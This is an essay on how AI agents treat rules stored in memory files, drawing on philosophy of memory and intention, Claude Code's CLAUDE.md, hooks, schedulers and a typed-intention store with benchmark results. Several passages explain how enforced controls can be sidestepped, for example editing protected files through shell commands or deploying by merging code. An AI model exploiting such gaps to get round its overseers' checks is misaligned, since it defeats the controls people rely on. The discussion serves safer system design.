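Barnett (2015), in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, imagines a detective who concludes from some clues that Professor Plum committed a murder, and later tells the chief of police without going over the clues again. Barnett argues that the detective's belief still rests on the clues, because the detective still knows them. The chief doesn't know them, so the chief's belief has to rest on reasons for trusting the detective. Years afterwards, the detective has forgotten the case and finds Plum's name in an old diary. The detective is now in the chief's position and has to decide how far to trust the diary.

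Barnett supports this with the case of someone who once believed one thing for good reasons and another for bad reasons, and wrote both beliefs in a diary. The person has since forgotten everything and reads the two entries, but not the reasons recorded elsewhere in the diary. It would be irrational to accept one entry and reject the other, since nothing the person has read favours either. The person's justification must therefore depend on how reliable the diary seems, not on how good the original reasons were. With ordinary memory, the person would still have the bad reasons and could give up only the belief based on them.

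Barnett concludes that memory preserves a belief along with the reasons for it, while a diary supplies a new reason, namely that the entry exists. The philosopher Tyler Burge makes a similar claim about what he calls preservative memory. When someone uses the third line of a proof in the fortieth, the third line keeps whatever justification it had before, and the person doesn't add the premise "I remember proving line three".

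Other philosophers dispute parts of this account. Mohan Matthen's *Is Memory Preservation* accepts that people may rely on what they remember without first showing that their memory is reliable, but questions Burge's view that memory simply preserves content. Longworth's *Preserving Reasons* (2021) defends the idea that testimony can preserve reasons too, so that a listener may believe something for the speaker's reasons. If Longworth is right, a note might also pass on its writer's reasons, but a reader who doesn't know those reasons can't use them to recognise an exception.

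The arguments are about beliefs, but they seem to apply to decisions too. A person who decided something on Monday and remembers it on Friday has nothing left to decide, because an intention is supposed to settle whether to act. Someone who finds the decision in a file learns that it exists but still has to decide whether to act on it.

A memory file that contains only a rule has no reasons to preserve, even if the file counts as the agent's own memory. Barnett accepts that Otto's notebook could preserve Otto's reasons as well as his beliefs if it were part of his mind, though Barnett doubts that it is. But in Barnett's version of the story, Otto has written down who gave him the address as well as the address itself.

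### An agent finds "do not deploy on Fridays"

Suppose an agent's memory file contains the line "do not deploy on Fridays", and on a Friday a user asks the agent to release a new checkout page.

If the agent treats the line as a decision it has kept, it declines and suggests Monday. This is quick, and the user can't easily argue the agent out of it. But the current session never made the decision. An earlier session may have written the line after a single deployment failed on a Friday. The agent would then defend a guess as firmly as a team policy.

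If the agent treats the line as testimony, it looks for evidence about the source. The file's history might show that the team's lead added it in March, which is a good reason to trust it. But if the agent goes on to ask whether Friday deployments are a bad idea, it weakens the rule to one consideration among several, and a user in a hurry can usually supply others. The agent will also face the same question again next Friday.

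The agent can avoid both problems by using evidence to check whether the rule is genuine and still in force, and leaving the team to judge whether it is wise. Similarly, employees often check that an unusual instruction really came from their manager, then follow it without repeating the manager's reasoning.

A bare line of text doesn't give the agent enough to check, as Barnett's diary example suggests. When Zhan and colleagues removed the sources from notes, agents acted on unauthorised claims about as often as on authorised ones. Claude Code now supplies a little of the missing evidence. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, it records when Claude last wrote to an automatic memory file, provided the file begins with a block of descriptive fields. But an old rule can look new, because the date changes when Claude rewrites the file.

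### When to reopen the question

Bratman doesn't think intentions should be permanent. It can be reasonable to reconsider one when circumstances differ from those the person had in mind. Deciding on a bad plan also doesn't make it a good one, and neither does writing it down.

Suppose that attackers begin stealing customers' data through a flaw in the product on a Friday afternoon, and the agent has a tested fix. The team adopted its rule to avoid trouble over the weekend, and following it now would cause more trouble than breaking it. An agent with only the five words can't tell that this case is different. It would have a better chance with a longer note:

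> Deployments are not allowed on Fridays because nobody is on call at weekends. Priya decided this on 3 March and can approve urgent security fixes. The rule should be reviewed if weekend cover starts.

This note gives the agent the reason for the rule, the person who can change it, one exception, and an event that should prompt a review. The agent can follow the rule without reconsidering it until the exception applies or the event occurs, like the bold Tileworld agent that reacted when its target vanished. It should then ask Priya, who has the authority to change the rule, instead of making the exception itself, though she can't answer if she is asleep.

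More detail also gives a persuasive user more ways to argue for an exception. Someone who wants a release today can easily describe almost any bug as a security problem. If the agent has to judge whether an exception applies, the note is still partly a cue.

### What CLAUDE.md does and doesn't guarantee

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads the relevant CLAUDE.md files, which contain written instructions, in full at the start of a session, provided each is no larger than 4 MiB. A user can type a command to see which memory files have loaded. An organisation can install a central file that individual users' settings can't exclude.

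This gets the text to the model but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic says compliance is least certain when instructions are vague or conflict. It advises keeping each file under 200 lines, because Claude follows longer ones less well, and writing instructions that can be checked, such as "Use 2-space indentation" rather than "Format code properly".

An administrator can also block particular tools, commands or file paths through settings that the software enforces. Yet one of Anthropic's examples of a central instruction file contains the line "Never push directly to main", which forbids sending changes straight to the official copy of a project's code. As an instruction, this line only makes the mistake less likely, so an administrator who wanted to prevent it would need to block the command as well.

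Written instructions are advisory, while permission rules, sandboxes (which limit what a program can reach) and isolation by the operating system are enforced. Soldani considers confusing these layers the most common cause of loss of control over agents. A company that puts its standards in CLAUDE.md has, in Soldani's words, "documented an intention". But it hasn't documented an intention of the agent's in Bratman's sense, since the agent may have no settled plan to comply.

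### Schedulers, permission checks and hooks

A scheduler stores a task and a time, and starts the task at that time. An agent with a scheduler doesn't have to remember that a report is due at nine on Thursday, much as people in the NeuroPage trial didn't have to remember when to take their tablets. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, a simple scheduler is close to blind commitment. If the client cancels the report on Wednesday, the scheduler will still start the job unless someone also cancels the entry. Soldani says that a scheduled Claude Code routine runs with every credential connected to the account, and that an automatic classifier may approve its actions instead of a person. A forgotten entry can therefore do a lot of damage.

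A permission check lets Claude Code pause before using a tool and ask the user to approve it, so nobody has to remember the rule in advance. This suits the ban on deleting email well, because the user confirms by answering the prompt, and the agent doesn't have to decide whether "looks good, carry on" counts as confirmation. But a user who faces hundreds of prompts may stop reading them, or approve a whole category. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* shows how to approve selected requests automatically, and warns that a rule with an overly broad pattern would approve every request, including writing files and running commands.

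Hooks can also refuse an action. In Anthropic's example, a hook protects several sensitive files, including one called .env, which programmers often use for passwords:

1. Claude asks to edit a file.
2. Before the edit happens, Claude Code passes the details to a short script.
3. The script compares the file's path with a list of protected names.
4. If it finds a match, the script ends with a code that blocks the edit, and Claude receives a message explaining why.

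A team could write a similar hook for its Friday rule, with a script that reads the clock and blocks the deployment command. The agent wouldn't need to notice that it was Friday, find the note or resist a persuasive user.

But the hook covers only the actions its author thought of. Anthropic points out that Claude could still change the protected files with shell commands, because the hook checks only the editing tools. Further rules can block some of those commands, and Anthropic suggests a sandbox to limit which files commands can write to. The Friday hook would have similar gaps. At many companies, adding code to the main copy of a project starts a deployment automatically, so an agent could deploy without running the blocked command. The team would also have to choose which time zone to use for Friday if its members work in Auckland and London.

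Hooks can support notes as well as replace them. Anthropic gives an example of a hook that puts a chosen reminder back into the context after every compaction, which is a simple form of constraint pinning. This ensures that the reminder reaches the model, but the model can still fail to follow it.

### Intentions as typed records

Schedulers and hooks suit fixed times and recognisable commands. Zhao and Wu built the Prospective Intention Store for a wider range of intentions, including ones that users later change. Each intention is a record with three parts:

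I = (φ, α, σ)

Here φ is the trigger, α is the action, and σ is the status, which can be pending, done or cancelled. If *V* is the evidence the agent has at a given step, the actions it should take are

D = { α : σ = pending and V satisfies φ }.

In other words, an action is due if its intention is still pending and the evidence shows that its trigger has occurred. At each step, the system goes through four operations:

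1. **Form:** A model looks for new intentions in the text and fills in their triggers and actions.
2. **Revise:** A model checks whether the text changes any existing intention. It can reschedule one, replace its action or cancel it, and ordinary code makes the change.
3. **Filter:** Code removes intentions that can't be due yet, for example because they are for another day.
4. **Decide:** A model asks for any missing information, such as the contents of an inbox, and then chooses which actions to take. Code marks those intentions as done.

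Suppose a user asks an agent to submit an expense claim when the finance portal opens. The record stays pending overnight without needing a summary. The next day, the filter keeps it on the list of things to check, and the model issues a request to check the portal. If the portal is open, the agent submits the claim and the code marks it as done, so the agent won't submit it twice.

The statuses closely match Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a goal. "Done" corresponds to success, and "cancelled" to a goal that is no longer relevant. No status covers an intention that has become impossible, so if the company abolished the portal, the record would presumably stay pending until someone cancelled it.

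The Store raised the overall score of all four models that Zhao and Wu tested on PM-Bench, the simulated week of everyday tasks. The table shows each result without and then with the Store. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Set-F1 | Changed tasks missed, out of 9 | Cross-day tasks missed, out of 7 | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% → 82.9% | 5 → 2 | 4 → 0 | 5 → 7 |
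| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% → 70.1% | 8 → 3 | 6 → 2 | 15 → 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% → 57.2% | 5 → 5 | 7 → 4 | 48 → 38 |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2% → 66.2% | 9 → 7 | 6 → 2 | 11 → 12 |

Code is good at keeping a record unchanged overnight, and the most consistent gain was on tasks that an agent heard about one day and had to do on another. DeepSeek-Chat missed none of these with the Store, whereas the to-do ledger in the original PM-Bench experiments seemed to make them harder.

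Handling changed tasks depends more on the model, because it has to recognise that a message cancels or moves something. Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a phone or laptop, still missed seven of the nine changed tasks, and Qwen3-8B did no better with the Store than without it. Qwen3.5-4B missed far fewer but took twice as many wrong actions.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the typed records. The Store also prompts the model to look up hidden information, which agents in PM-Bench rarely did unprompted. Zhao and Wu haven't yet tested the four operations separately. When Bei and colleagues repeatedly erased the pending intentions in their own system, its score hardly fell on two models. The Store also makes an agent slower. DeepSeek-Chat took about 16 minutes to complete the week with it, up from just over one minute without it, and its main prompts used about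 two and a half times as many tokens.

### Vague triggers

A program can check whether it is nine o'clock, but not whether a client seems unhappy or a draft is nearly ready, so the Store gives triggers that need judgement to a model. Anthropic similarly offers hooks in which a Claude model evaluates the condition, for decisions that need judgement. A separate check may help, since the model making it has only one question to answer while the agent is busy with its task. But the rule then depends again on how often a model judges correctly.

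Sometimes the user can replace a vague trigger with a precise one. "Until I confirm" is hard to interpret in a chat, but software could list the emails the agent proposes to delete, with a button to approve the deletion. Pressing it would lift the ban only for those emails. If-then plans also benefit from precise triggers.

Many useful instructions would no longer serve their purpose if someone made them this precise. "Tell me if anything in these contracts looks odd" covers problems the user hasn't thought of, and any list of triggers would leave some of them out.

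### Exceptions nobody foresaw

The Friday hook would block the urgent security fix along with everything else. The team may want this, because the agent then has to find a person who can lift the block. But if nobody is available, the hook will keep blocking the fix, and the attackers can go on stealing data all weekend.

An override makes the rule depend on whoever can use it. If the agent can switch off the hook in an emergency, it has to judge what counts as an emergency, and the rule is no safer than that judgement. If only Priya can switch it off, she has to be reachable. Claude Code can log changes to its settings files during a session or stop a change from taking effect, and Soldani notes that users can't unset a policy their organisation manages centrally. Such controls stop an agent or a careless colleague from removing a rule, but they also slow down a colleague with a good reason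 to remove it.

### Wrong entries

Enforcement makes a system follow an entry more reliably, even when the entry is wrong. If the model that forms an intention records "Tuesday" when the user said "Thursday", the Store will keep the wrong day and may prompt the action two days early. A scheduler will repeat a one-time payment that was entered as recurring. If a hook's author types the wrong folder name, the hook will protect that folder and leave the important one unprotected.

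An agent that reads an ordinary note may notice the mistake. In the room-booking test, most of the models ignored an old note when a current calendar entry contradicted it. The script behind a hook makes only the comparisons its author wrote into it, so it would have kept to the old room. Taking a decision away from the model protects it from the model's errors, but also removes the model's chance to catch an error in the rule.

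Someone therefore has to check these entries before relying on them, and again when circumstances change. A user can easily test a block on deleting email by asking the agent to delete one unimportant message. An intention that is due only once, next March, is harder to test, because the user may not discover what the agent recorded until the day has passed.
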